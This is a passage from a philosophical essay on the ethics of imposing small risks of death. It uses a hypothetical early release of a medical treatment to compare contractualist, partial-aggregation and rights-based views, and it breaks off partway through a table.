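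Suikkanen uses this to defend the risky vaccine in Frick's example. A child who dies can object both to her death and to the 1-in-1,000 risk of it. A child paralysed by the safe vaccine can object both to the paralysis and to having been certain to suffer it. Suikkanen says the paralysed child's combined claim can be the stronger one if we give enough weight to risk. But the weight would have to be enormous, because the certainty of paralysis, counted separately from the paralysis itself, would have to make up the whole difference between losing the use of a leg and dying. Suikkanen also points out that we can choose the weight to match the verdicts we already find plausible. He regards this as an advantage, but it means the theory helps us little in deciding which verdicts are right.

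### The person who gains nothing

The defence of the risky vaccine depends on being able to tell each child truthfully that the vaccine gave her the best chance of survival. This can't be said to someone who could never have caught the disease. If a live vaccine spreads to her, it only lowers her chance of survival, and a guardian who cared only about her would refuse it.

Her claim may still be outweighed, because an ex ante contractualist compares it with other people's. Endörfer applies this comparison to Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path. A one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm gives Jeb a weaker claim than a traveller who would have to give up flying for life, so the ex ante view permits air travel even though he gets nothing from it. In this sense, a risk can be justified to someone who gains nothing from it by showing her that somebody else has a stronger claim.

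Morgan-Knapp sets a stricter test, under which governments should allow a risky activity only if nobody can expect to lose from it overall. Aviation would fail this test if considered alone, because the Amish don't fly but could be hit by falling debris. Morgan-Knapp points out that we can usually change who loses. For example, a tax on air travel could pay for medical care or schools in Amish communities, and the benefit would easily exceed the tiny risk from debris.

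His test is more convincing when such a transfer is cheap. Jeb can then reject air travel without the transfer, because adding it would cost each passenger very little. When no transfer is possible, he would have to insist that everyone stop flying, which is much less clearly reasonable. In NARROW, the agency might pay for road crossings or health checks that reduce each exposed person's risk of death by more than 1 in 100,000. Each person would then be safer overall, and the case would be more like SHARED. Compensating victims afterwards, by contrast, does not improve the chances of someone who may be killed.

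### The verdicts on early release

In SHARED, the early release raises everyone's chance of survival by 9 in 100,000. Nobody has an ex ante claim against it, and everyone has a claim against waiting, so the agency may release the treatment.

In NARROW, each possible patient has a claim to a 1-in-10,000 better chance of survival, and each exposed person has a claim against a 1-in-100,000 risk. The patient's claim is ten times as strong, so the release is permissible. Strictly, the comparison also implies that waiting would be wrong, unless a claim not to be killed counts for at least ten times as much as an equally large claim to be saved.

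In WIDE, the exposed person's claim is ten times as strong as any beneficiary's, so the release is wrong, even though it would save and kill the same numbers of people as the release in NARROW.

Ex post, the three versions look alike. Someone dies whatever the agency does, so the strongest claim on each side is a claim against death. Whether the release is permissible then depends on whether the agency may break the tie by counting the people on each side. Scanlon thinks it may, for the reason he gives in the case of the two rocks. If he is right, the release is permissible in all three versions. Endörfer uses the same reasoning to defend ambulances that kill one person for every two they save. Rüger notes that philosophers dispute Scanlon's original argument for breaking ties, but he finds it very plausible that two equal claims outweigh one. If numbers cannot break ties, the contractualist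 has no reason to prefer saving 100 people to saving ten, and perhaps the agency should toss a coin.

*Numbers without aggregation* (2023) offers a way to favour the larger group without adding up claims. It argues that everyone with something at stake in a rescue has a right to a say, and that the rescuer should do what they would decide if each had one vote. The 100 people who would die waiting would outvote the ten who would die from the release. However, this works less well if people vote before they know their fates. In NARROW, a million possible patients would tie with a million exposed people. In WIDE, 100 million beneficiaries would outvote the exposed million, even though each beneficiary has much less at stake. These results are nearly the opposite of the ex ante verdicts, so an advocate of voting would have to explain why someone with a small stake should get a full vote.

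Suikkanen's view avoids the tie in a different way. In WIDE, someone killed by the treatment can object to her death and to having lived under a 1-in-100,000 risk. Someone who dies waiting can object to her death and to an extra risk of only 1 in 1,000,000. The objections to death balance, so the agency should compare the risks and wait. In SHARED and NARROW, waiting carries the larger risk, so the agency should release the treatment.

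| View | SHARED | NARROW | WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, strongest claim decides | Release | Release | Wait |
| Morgan-Knapp: nobody may expect to lose | Release | Wait, unless the exposed people gain in some other way | Wait, unless the exposed people gain in some other way |
| Ex post, numbers break ties | Release | Release | Release |
| Ex post, numbers do not break ties | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
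| Suikkanen: harm and risk combined | Release | Release | Wait |

The ex post verdicts also depend on the deaths being independent. Suppose instead that the treatment has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all one million exposed people at once, so it will probably kill nobody. Steuwer uses a similar example to show that an ex post contractualist who discounts unlikely harms must find this gamble much easier to justify than ten scattered deaths. That is odd for a view whose main attraction is that it takes the eventual victims seriously.

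### Should it matter how the benefit is spread?

The ex ante view treats NARROW and WIDE differently only because the same benefit is spread over more people. The release is permissible only if the 100 lives saved come from a group of fewer than ten million, because only then is each beneficiary's claim stronger than each exposed person's. With 100 million beneficiaries, the treatment would have to save more than 1,000 lives to justify a release that would lead to ten deaths.

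One reply is that contractualism is meant to do exactly this. Steuwer's argument about a related case can be adapted here. A beneficiary in WIDE could not permissibly reduce her own risk of death by 1 in 1,000,000 by exposing a stranger to a risk ten times as large. People may normally give their own safety some priority, so if even she may not do this, she can hardly complain when an impartial agency refuses to do it for her. In NARROW, a patient would reduce her own risk by ten times as much as she raised the stranger's. That is more like driving to hospital in an emergency, which most people accept.

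This explains well why no single beneficiary in WIDE can demand the release. But there are 100 beneficiaries for every exposed person, and the argument gives their numbers no weight. In *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, Bognar argues against using contractualism to decide how strictly to limit people's movements in a pandemic. Such decisions often involve small effects on very large numbers of people, as in WIDE.

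John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the same tension in preventive medicine. Slightly reducing everyone's risk may prevent more deaths than treating a few high-risk patients, so saving the most lives can conflict with helping the people at greatest risk. John thinks ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many of these cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

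Spreading the risk instead of the benefit has worse consequences. Suppose that a treatment would save 100 people out of 100 million, as in WIDE, but would expose 300 million others to a 1-in-2,000,000 risk of death each, for an expected 150 deaths. Each beneficiary's claim is twice as strong as each exposed person's, so the ex ante view supports releasing the treatment even though it would be expected to kill more people than it saves. This conflicts with the view's original purpose, which was to protect individuals from being sacrificed for a greater total benefit.

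The verdict in WIDE also depends on every beneficiary gaining equally, which is rarely true of a disease. When only the strongest claim counts, one person's prospects can reverse the verdict, whatever everyone else's are. If one patient among the 100 million had a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying during the delay, her claim would be the strongest, and the agency could release the treatment. If one exposed person had a 1-in-100 chance of a fatal reaction, the verdict would reverse again.

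Frick accepts that the ex ante view cannot be all of morality. He imagines a trapped miner who will die unless the mine's owners spend all their money on rescuing him. They could instead spend it on safety, which would reduce every other miner's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. With 100 other miners, the safety spending would save two lives on average. Frick would still rescue the trapped man, who faces certain death and so has by far the strongest claim. With a million other miners, the safety spending would save about 20,000 lives. The trapped man still has the strongest claim, but Frick thinks it would be wrong to rescue him. He concludes that contractualism explains part of what makes acts right, and that people's overall well-being matters too.

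Rüger calls this ad hoc. He argues that if contractualists can appeal to overall well-being whenever they dislike their theory's answer, it is unclear what the theory adds, and an ex post contractualist could make the same move. He also points out that appealing to overall well-being doesn't help with the hostages in opaque boxes, because letting the villain kill one of them produces the better total there too. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) goes further and argues that contractualist principles for risk either fail or amount to aggregation.

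It is reasonable to believe that both individual claims and total well-being matter, and most people probably do, but Frick does not say how to weigh one against the other. He suggests that some number of expected deaths would outweigh the trapped miner's claim, but leaves open whether it is more or less than 20. In WIDE, the release would save ten people for each person it kills. Even a firm answer about the miner would not settle WIDE, because the release kills people, whereas the mine's owners only fail to rescue them.

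The contrast between NARROW and WIDE is therefore better evidence that the distribution of a benefit matters than that distribution settles what to do. It seems harder to justify a risk to someone when no other person has as much at stake, and an agency should require a higher ratio of lives saved to lives lost before it imposes such a risk. But if saving enough lives can ever justify the release in WIDE, the small claims of the 100 million must count together in some way, because no single claim is strong enough to justify it.

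## May many small chances of death be added together?

If the small claims of 100 million people in WIDE can be added together, we need to explain why the disappointment of millions of football viewers can't be added together and weighed against Jones's electric shocks. One answer is *partial aggregation*, the view that we may add up claims only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim against it.

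### Voorhoeve's rule

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve gives the best-known version in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). It has four steps.

1. Give each person a claim, which is stronger the more she stands to lose and the worse off she would otherwise be.
2. Identify which claims compete, meaning that we cannot satisfy them all.
3. Ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The remaining claims are *relevant*.
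4. Add up the relevant claims on each side, weighted by their strength, and choose the side with the larger total.

Suppose a hospital can either save one young man from dying of appendicitis or save several other people from losing a leg. If losing a leg is a fifth as bad as dying, the hospital should save six people's legs rather than the man's life. If the choice were instead between saving the man and sparing other people a mild headache, the headaches would not count under the third step, and the hospital should save the man even if a billion people would suffer one.

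Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking whether a person could permissibly put her own claim first. Someone who can either prevent his own paralysis or cure a stranger's fatal illness may choose to prevent his paralysis, but he may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64 percent agreed that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is unrepresentative, even of philosophers.

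The rule covers only cases where we know what will happen to each person. The simplest way to extend it is to treat a 1-in-1,000,000 risk of death as a harm one millionth as bad as death. In WIDE, each beneficiary then has a tenth as much at stake as each exposed person. A man may presumably save his own foot rather than a stranger's life, even if losing a foot is only a tenth as bad as dying. If a tenth is enough to make a claim relevant, all 100 million claims count, and together they outweigh the claims of the exposed million by ten to one. But if the same 100 lives saved were spread over a billion people, each would have only a hundredth as much at stake as an exposed person, and their claims might no longer count.

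### A hundred Texans and eight million New Yorkers

Everyone in WIDE faces a tiny risk. The choice is harder when some people face a tiny risk of death and others face certain death. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines that 100 Texans are about to die and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. You know everyone's name, and you can either save the Texans or remove the danger to the New Yorkers. Removing the danger prevents 8,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800 expected deaths.

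If a tiny risk of death gives someone only a minor claim, as a headache would, the New Yorkers' claims are excluded at the third step and you should save the Texans. If it gives her a serious claim because she may lose her life, all eight million claims count and you should protect New York.

The usual ex ante and ex post versions of partial aggregation both favour the Texans. Ex ante, no New Yorker can complain of more than a 1-in-10,000 risk. Ex post, the chance that anyone in New York will die is also only 1 in 10,000. Francis argues that both versions are wrong.

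### Identified and statistical lives

Francis argues against the ex ante version by changing the example so that a random draw will select 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Ted's is an *identified life* because you know who will die without your help, while the 800 are *statistical lives* because you know roughly how many people will die but not who. Each New Yorker's risk is still 1 in 10,000, so under the ex ante version you should save Ted and let 800 people die.

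Frick would answer, as he does about the trapped miner, that people's overall well-being also matters. Francis replies that well-being must then count in a way that lets 800 deaths outweigh one without letting headaches outweigh a death. Anyone who could explain how would already have the theory of partial aggregation we were looking for.

Steuwer defends priority for identified people by showing that rejecting it makes three common judgments circular. Most people would give all 40 million Californians a vaccine against a disease that causes a two-month limp, even if the vaccine killed about ten of them at random. Most would also let one man lose a leg to prevent ten random deaths. But they would save the man's leg rather than spare any number of people a temporary limp. Preventing the limps therefore beats preventing the deaths, which beats saving the leg, which beats preventing the limps.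 Steuwer avoids the circle by rejecting the second judgment and saving the man's leg rather than preventing the ten deaths.

Francis points out that partial aggregation leads to circular rankings even without risk. For example, enough lost legs might outweigh a death, and enough broken fingers might outweigh those legs, yet no number of broken fingers would outweigh the death. This is a problem for both philosophers. Since giving up one judgment would not remove all the circles, avoiding them seems a poor reason to let 800 people die to save Ted.

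### Three lotteries

Francis's objection to the ex post version uses three lotteries, each with 100 million tickets. In each, whoever holds the winning ticket dies, and you can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger.

- In the first lottery, 99 million people hold one ticket each.
- In the second, Ted holds 99 million tickets and nobody else has any.
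- In the third, Bill holds one ticket and nobody else has any.

Ted will almost certainly die, so no number of broken fingers should stop you from saving him. The first lottery also has a 99 percent chance of killing one person, so an ex post theorist will treat it the same way and ignore the broken fingers. But nobody would ignore 99 million broken fingers to spare Bill a 1-in-100-million risk. We drive people with broken fingers to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians in some danger.

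Each person in the first lottery faces the same risk as Bill. The ex post theorist must therefore say that a broken finger counts against Bill's claim but stops counting when enough other people hold tickets too. That judges a claim's relevance against the combined risk to a crowd, although partial aggregation was supposed to respect the separateness of persons by judging relevance between individuals.

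Otsuka replies, as in his example of the dust over California, that whoever dies will be a real person with a strong claim. Francis asks who has this strong claim before the draw. It can't be Bill, whose claim is weak when he is the only entrant, and the same is true of everyone else. This is a good argument if claims depend on each person's prospects. Someone who cares about how many people will die, rather than about claims, can ignore it, but she then needs another explanation of why headaches cannot outweigh a death. Francis challenges ex post theorists to provide one.

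### Separating weight from relevance

Francis's solution is to measure a claim's strength in two ways. The claim's *weight*, which is how much it adds to the total if it is relevant, is based on the risk. Its ability to remain relevant when it competes with stronger claims is based on the harm.

If a person has a probability *p* of suffering a harm of size *h*, the weight of her claim is *p* × *h*. Let *W* be the weight of the heaviest claim on the other side, and let *k* be the fraction of *W* below which we ignore a claim. The two tests for relevance are then:

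- standard ex ante version: *p* × *h* ≥ *k* × *W*
- Francis's version: *h* ≥ *k* × *W*

Francis does not propose a value for *k*. If *k* is 1/100 and a death counts as 1, a Texan's claim has a weight of 1, so a competing claim has to reach 0.01. A New Yorker's claim fails the standard test with a score of 0.0001 but passes Francis's test with a score of 1. The New Yorkers' claims then add up to 800, against 100 for the Texans.

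A small risk of death cannot rule out other people's claims in the same way, because *W* still depends on probability. We can therefore count the broken fingers despite Bill's tiny risk of death.

The drawback is that trivial benefits can now outweigh deaths if the risk is spread thinly enough. Suppose the early release would cure headaches instead of saving lives, and a headache is a millionth as bad as death. Each exposed person's claim has a weight of only 1/100,000, which is too small to exclude the headaches from consideration. The agency could therefore release a remedy expected to kill ten people if it cured more than ten million headaches, even though no number of cured headaches would be enough if ten named people were certain to die.

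Francis accepts this kind of result and defends it with the example of in-flight entertainment. Outdoor air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to spending, making seat-back screens accounts for 100 to 330 deaths a year. It is not obvious that we should stop making the screens, though we probably should if the factories were certain to poison several known people with a rare allergy. The example suggests that people react differently to deaths from small risks spread across many people than to the deaths of known individuals. But they may tolerate the pollution only because they have never connected it with the screens, just as nobody can see which patients died because a drug came late.

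### When everyone faces the same danger at once

We can't tell from each person's risk how many people are likely to die together. Steuwer compares three ways of exposing each of 40 million Californians to a 1-in-40-million risk of death.

| What happens | Chance that at least one person dies | At least two | At least three | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A giant roulette wheel drops a ball on one random person | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
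| A separate gun points at each person and may fire | 63% | 26% | 8% | 1 |
| A gas may turn toxic and kill everyone | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

The risks from the guns are independent, while the risk from the gas is shared: with the gas, either everyone dies or nobody does. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases. It equals the chance of at least one death, plus the chance of at least two, and so on. For the gas, each of these 40 million chances is 1 in 40 million, so they add up to one expected death.

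An ex ante theorist treats the three cases alike. The usual ex post theorist measures the strongest claim by the chance that at least one person dies, so she gets the odd result that the gas is far easier to justify than the wheel.

The obvious solution is to add up the 40 million small claims against the gas. Steuwer asks why we could not then add up the football viewers' claims against Jones. Francis would answer that each Californian may lose her life, while each viewer can lose only fifteen minutes of a match. Steuwer objects that this kind of answer would give tiny risks too much influence. Suppose you can save only one of two dying strangers, and only the first needs an ambulance, which would put someone else at a tiny risk. If that risk counts, you must save the second stranger, and the first loses any chance of rescue because of a danger that people normally ignore. That result is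 bad, though it seems less bad than treating a threat to 40 million lives as trivial.

Another repair considers each possible outcome separately. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, examines a version in which we decide which claims are relevant within each outcome, weight them by the outcome's probability, and add them up. If the gas turns toxic, 40 million people have full claims against death, so those claims count in this version. But it fails in a simpler case. Suppose we can either rescue a trapped miner or cure a vast number of sore throats, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the miner is already dead. In the outcome where she is dead, no stronger claim competes with the sore throats, so they count. If a sore throat is a millionth as bad as death, about a billion of them would outweigh her life, although she is almost certainly alive. Rescuers can rarely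 be certain of success, so this version would hardly ever prevent trivial benefits from outweighing someone's life.

### Risking a million lives to save five

A variant of the early-release case shows how much depends on this dispute. Suppose five patients, whose names the agency knows, will certainly die unless it releases the treatment now. The release has a single 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all one million exposed people, none of whom can benefit, and otherwise harms nobody. Releasing the treatment saves five people but causes ten expected deaths.

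| View | If the risks were independent | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full summing | Wait | Wait |
| Francis | Wait | Wait |
| Usual ex ante partial aggregation | Release | Release |
| Usual ex post partial aggregation | Wait | Release |

On the usual ex ante and ex post versions, the shared gamble is permissible because a 1-in-100,000 chance of death is too small to count against a patient's certain death. These verdicts do not account for any special objection to killing, which would make the release harder to justify.

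Under the ex ante version, the verdict depends on whether we know who the patients are. If the five people saved would be a random few of a million possible patients, each patient's chance of survival would rise by only 1 in 200,000. The exposed people would then have the strongest claims, and the agency should wait. The verdict would reverse even though the numbers of people saved and endangered would stay the same.

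The number of people exposed, by contrast, makes no difference in either of the usual versions. If eight billion people each faced the same 1-in-100,000 chance of death, the expected number of deaths would be 80,000, but each person's claim would be no stronger. Both versions would still allow the agency to take the risk to save five people. Because they ignore the difference between endangering a million people and endangering everyone alive, they are a poor guide to small chances of catastrophe.

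The same reasoning makes it hard to justify preventing catastrophes. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, a paper mainly about future people, Curran (2022) imagines a philanthropist who can either pay to treat ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI-related disaster will kill all 100 million people in a country, saving 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that both ex ante and ex post opponents of aggregation must still choose the ten patients. She acknowledges that this reasoning probably also counts against much of what we do to prevent natural disasters, and that some readers will take it as a reason to reject limits on aggregation.

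### The case for taking the gamble

The best defence of the gamble starts from what the agency could honestly tell the five patients if it waited. It could not say that their deaths will save ten other people, because there is no possible outcome in which ten people die. It could be 99.999 percent sure that releasing the treatment would have harmed nobody. Curran makes the same point about her philanthropist, and argues that an expected number of deaths matters morally only when we can use it to predict roughly what will happen.

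Curran also considers what each exposed person could reasonably refuse. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road, and nobody else can help. Crossing gives him a very small chance of being killed, but most people would think he should go. If he may not put his own tiny risk ahead of a child's life, then by Voorhoeve's test his claim is irrelevant to the child's. Steuwer argues against the beneficiaries in WIDE that an impartial agency need not do for them what they could not permissibly do for themselves. The same argument applies to the exposed people here.

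Francis instead asks whether counting the smaller claims would disrespect the person with the most to lose. Telling a dying man that we are letting him die to prevent headaches would be disrespectful, but telling the Texans that we were protecting eight million people from a chance of death does not seem to be.

Harry's case is also less like the agency's than it first appears. He runs one small risk to save one child, whereas the agency has a million people each run a small risk to save five. If the five lives saved are divided equally among the million, each person's 1-in-100,000 risk saves 1/200,000 of a life. Harry would have no duty to cross the road if doing so improved the child's chance of survival by only half as much as it reduced his own. An opponent of aggregation can reply that if one exposed person could refuse for everyone, and did, all five patients would die. But the agency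 is deciding for all million people at once, and it is odd to ignore the other 999,999 when working out what it may ask of each one.

The agency can also be less sure that nobody will be harmed if it keeps taking such gambles. After 1,000 of them, it would have saved 5,000 patients, with about a 1 percent chance of at least one disaster that kills a million people. If the same million were exposed every time, each of them would face about a 1 percent risk of death, which is no longer negligible. The agency would then have a strong reason to reject the whole series, even though it could have defended each release at the time.

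Steuwer allows that a large enough number of statistical victims can override individual claims, just as many philosophers think we may violate a right to prevent a catastrophe. This limit would stop an agency from endangering everyone alive for the sake of five patients. But it has to take account of probability, or almost everything would be forbidden because it carries some remote chance of disaster. If it does so by counting expected deaths, the agency must add up small chances of death after all, and the remaining dispute is over how large the total must be to outweigh the five.

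## Is there a right not to be put at risk?

The theories discussed so far compare how much each person stands to lose. They mostly leave aside whether the agency would cause the loss or only fail to prevent it. An exposed person in NARROW may think this distinction matters most, because the treatment might kill her even though she was never at risk of dying from the disease.

### Killing ten and failing to save a hundred

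Most people believe that harming someone is harder to justify than failing to help someone. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients, even though four more people would live. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) explains such judgments by the duties that rights create, which are primarily duties not to do certain things to people and only under certain conditions duties to help them. He adds that nobody may sacrifice one person for another, or even for many others. On this view, saving the 100 patients does not justify the ten deaths, because the ten people's right not to be killed was stronger than the 100 patients' right to be saved.

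The surgeon's case differs from the agency's, however, because he needs the visitor's organs, while the agency has no use for the exposed people and would be glad if the treatment never reached them. An example from the philosopher Philippa Foot is closer. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect, but Foot still thought it would be wrong to make the gas.

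Other examples suggest the opposite. Many people think a bystander may turn a runaway tram away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. But she redirects an existing danger, while the hospital and the agency create a new one. If causing a death counts *k* times as heavily as failing to prevent one, the early release is justified only if 10 × *k* is less than 100, so *k* must be less than ten. Foot's example suggests that *k* is more than five when someone creates a new danger, which doesn't settle whether the release is justified. A single number also probably cannot capture the difference between killing and letting die.

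A regulator who delays a treatment may also be doing more than failing to help. If a company is ready to sell the treatment and the agency forbids it, the agency is stopping a rescue. Holding back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns is much worse than simply not helping the swimmer. But if the lifeguard could reach the swimmer only by driving through a crowd, holding him back would protect the crowd. So whether the agency wrongs the patients by forbidding the sale depends on whether the company has a right to endanger the people exposed to the risk.

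### Can a risk wrong someone who is never hurt?

The release will kill about ten of the million people it exposes and leave the rest unharmed. If it violates only the rights of the ten who die, the agency must weigh those rights against the needs of 100 patients. If it infringes the right of everyone it endangers, the agency must justify a million infringements.

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The gun does not fire, and the neighbour never finds out. Even so, no amount of enjoyment could justify the act, anyone nearby would have been justified in using force to stop him, and the state would be justified in punishing him. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right, and the obvious candidate is a right not to be put at risk. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*,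 McCarthy (1997) calls the claim that we have such a right the Risk Thesis.

It is harder to explain what the sleeping neighbour has lost. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, whose argument Steigleder summarises, denies that a risk is itself a harm. Suppose a toxin in the air will make a quarter of a group of workers ill. If the world is deterministic, each worker either has the characteristics that make the toxin dangerous to him or does not. The 25 percent figure describes the group and our ignorance about its members, and is not a further harm to any one worker. Perry still thinks that exposing the workers can infringe their rights, because people have an interest in the security of their more basic interests.

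Oberdiek (2012) instead argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that imposing a risk on someone affects her autonomy even if it causes no material harm. In his later book, he compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Someone who never steps where the trap lies is unhurt, but she has lost the option of stepping there safely.

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book for Jotwell, doubts that lost options are the real problem. He imagines a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any moment, whatever the patient does, so it makes none of her choices more dangerous than the others. Yet leaving it there is a serious thing to do to her. A virus that spreads from vaccinated people is like the sponge if those exposed cannot avoid it. They have reason to mind the chance of dying itself. That supports Perry's explanation better than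 Oberdiek's, although it leaves open how small a chance can still infringe a right.

### Why a right against every risk forbids too much

If the right were absolute and covered every risk, it would forbid a woman to make toast, because she could start a fire that kills her neighbour. It would also forbid her to drive or fly. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*. An absolute right would forbid even SHARED, where the release makes every exposed person safer, unless all of them consented.

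The simplest repair is to say that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Robert Nozick, whose 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* made the problem well known, did not think a believer in natural rights could adopt one. As Hansson reports, Nozick pointed out that this tradition has no lower limit for harms that are certain, so even stealing a pin infringes the owner's rights. It is hard to justify protecting people against the loss of a pin but not against a small chance of death.

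A threshold also gives strange results when many people are exposed. McCarthy describes a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1-in-1,000,000 risk. Using the river leads to 100,000 times as many expected deaths (1 instead of 0.00001). But if the threshold lies between the two risks, only using the pond infringes a right.

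In the early-release case, an agency could easily exploit such a threshold. If the limit were slightly lower than 1 in 100,000, the agency could comply by exposing ten million people to a tenth of the risk each. Ten people would still die, and the agency would have infringed nobody's rights. A threshold is therefore a poor rule for a government, though it may be sensible for a single driver, who cannot spread her risk over a million people.

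Steigleder proposes a different limit, based on the freedom of the person who acts. He argues that people have a right, within certain limits, to do things that endanger others, because a general ban would take away too much of their freedom. This is a good defence of everyday acts such as making toast, but it does little to justify the early release, because a public agency has no personal freedom to protect and must justify the risk by the release's benefits to other people.

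### Rights that give way

McCarthy keeps the right against every risk but denies that it is absolute. He follows Judith Jarvis Thomson, who distinguished *infringing* a right from *violating* it. I infringe your right if I do something you have a right that I not do, and I violate it if I also lack sufficient justification. If I will die without a drug that you have plenty of, and you are away on holiday, I can take some without acting wrongly, though I infringe your property right and owe you compensation.

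McCarthy argues that infringing a right is generally permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. He measures the burden of a risk as the harm multiplied by its probability, so everyday risks are small enough for ordinary convenience to justify them. Speeding normally needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital.

McCarthy suggests that the good must probably be much greater than the burden. He also mentions a further condition from Thomson, that at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. NARROW meets this condition but WIDE does not, so the release could be permissible only in NARROW. These verdicts match those of ex ante contractualism and have the same weakness, because they depend on how thinly the benefit is spread.

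Critics complain that McCarthy's view trivializes rights, since it seems odd that a wish for toast could outweigh anybody's right to anything. McCarthy answers that we probably take small risks to large numbers of people less seriously than we should. This is a fair reply in the early-release case, where risks that look trivial individually will kill ten people.

He has more trouble with an example in which he takes a Sunday drive for pleasure and exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. The drive seems permissible, but playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet and a million chambers does not, although the risk and the pleasure are the same. McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in the player's intention to impose the risk. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who agrees to play the game only because someone has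 promised him toast. He doesn't want to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly better. If the man instead used a working toaster only because he hoped to burn down the house next door, we would think badly of him but would not think it right to break his fingers to stop him.

### The duty to compensate

If infringing a right creates a duty to compensate, and every risk infringes a right, then people owe compensation for nearly everything they do. One way to meet the duty is to pay everyone who is exposed. McCarthy mentions a one-in-ten-million risk from driving past someone. At the US health department's figure of $13.6 million per statistical life, the driver would owe $1.36 to each person she passed. The real risk is surely much lower, but she would still have to find and pay them all, so the duty would again paralyze ordinary activity.

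The other way is to pay only the people who are hurt. Most drivers would then owe nothing. But the sleeping neighbour would also be owed nothing, although the player infringed his right, so the payment would no longer match the infringement. Few drivers could pay for a death out of their own pockets, so if driving is permissible only for those who can compensate any victim, most people would need insurance to drive. Even with insurance, nobody can compensate the person who dies.

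These objections are stronger against private individuals than against a government. An agency can keep a register and collect taxes, and paying a million people $136 each would cost $136 million. A duty to compensate might therefore be a reasonable condition on early release, even if it would be absurd for everyday risks such as making toast.

### Normal and abnormal risks

Smith thinks the puzzles arise because philosophers measure risk only by probability. He proposes a second measure, *normic risk*, which depends on how abnormal it would be for an act to lead to harm. An outcome is abnormal if it would need some special explanation beyond the act itself. If a toaster starts a fatal fire, we ask whether the wiring was faulty and why nobody put the fire out. A death in a game of Russian roulette needs no such explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. Adding more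 empty chambers makes a death less probable, but it still wouldn't need a special explanation.

On this view, people have a right against high normic risks. Russian roulette infringes this right however many chambers the gun has, but making toast doesn't. Smith connects the right to responsibility, because a harm that needs a special explanation is partly due to something outside the agent's control.

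Spreading a normic risk over many people does not eliminate it. If it would be normal for somebody in a group to be harmed, it must be normal for some particular member to be harmed. Pouring poison into a river that people drink from therefore infringes the right of everyone downstream who could normally swallow a harmful dose. But Smith accepts that if there were a fence and penalties for trespassing, the poisoning might no longer infringe their rights, even if there were still a 64 percent chance that someone would climb over and be poisoned.

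Whether the early release infringes rights depends on how the treatment kills. If it causes a known fatal reaction in one person out of 100,000, a death from that reaction needs no special explanation, and the agency infringes the rights of all million people exposed. If it kills only when a factory makes a mistake, as in the Cutter incident, each death is abnormal and the agency may infringe no one's rights. It is hard to see why the exposed people should have a weaker objection in the second case when ten of them will die in both.

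Road deaths raise the same problem on a national scale. Each fatal crash has a special explanation, such as a drunk driver or a patch of ice, so on Smith's account it would be normal for nobody to die on the roads. Yet a year without a road death in the United States would be astonishing. Smith can reply that he never meant "normal" to mean "frequent". That is consistent, and his measure explains why we react differently to the toaster and the gun. But an agency that can predict ten deaths is accountable for them, whether or not each one will have an unusual cause.

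### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from the right against risk and asks when something can override it. He reaches his answer by repairing a series of rules.

1. Allow a risk if a greater benefit outweighs it. This lets one person's gain justify another's danger, which is what the right was supposed to prevent.
2. Allow a risk only if the exposed person herself gains more than she loses. Strangers' driving is of no use to her, so this would stop nearly all traffic.
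3. Also allow a risk if several people impose the same kind of risk on one another and she benefits from the arrangement. This permits driving, but not exchanges between different kinds of risk.
4. Allow a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. She may then live beside one factory and buy from another.
5. Require the system to be equitable as well.

The last step deals with a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and another enjoys most of the benefits. The dangerous jobs might leave the lower class slightly better off than it would be outside society, so the fourth rule would allow them. The fifth rule gives each exposed person a right to a fair share of the advantages.

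Hansson's final principle is that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He contrasts this with ordinary risk analysis, which assesses whether a risk is acceptable in itself. Under his principle, the agency has to explain why it is acceptable to expose Ms. Smith in particular.

SHARED passes easily, because everyone is safer overall and shares the danger and the benefit equally. A single release in NARROW or WIDE fails, because the exposed people get nothing in return.

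The verdict may change if the release is part of a practice in which people take turns being exposed. Suppose the agency faces many such decisions, each about a different disease, and over time exposes everyone equally often. The table shows what happens to each person by the time everyone has been exposed once.

| Version | Releases needed | Times each person is exposed | Times each person can benefit | Overall change in each person's chance of survival |
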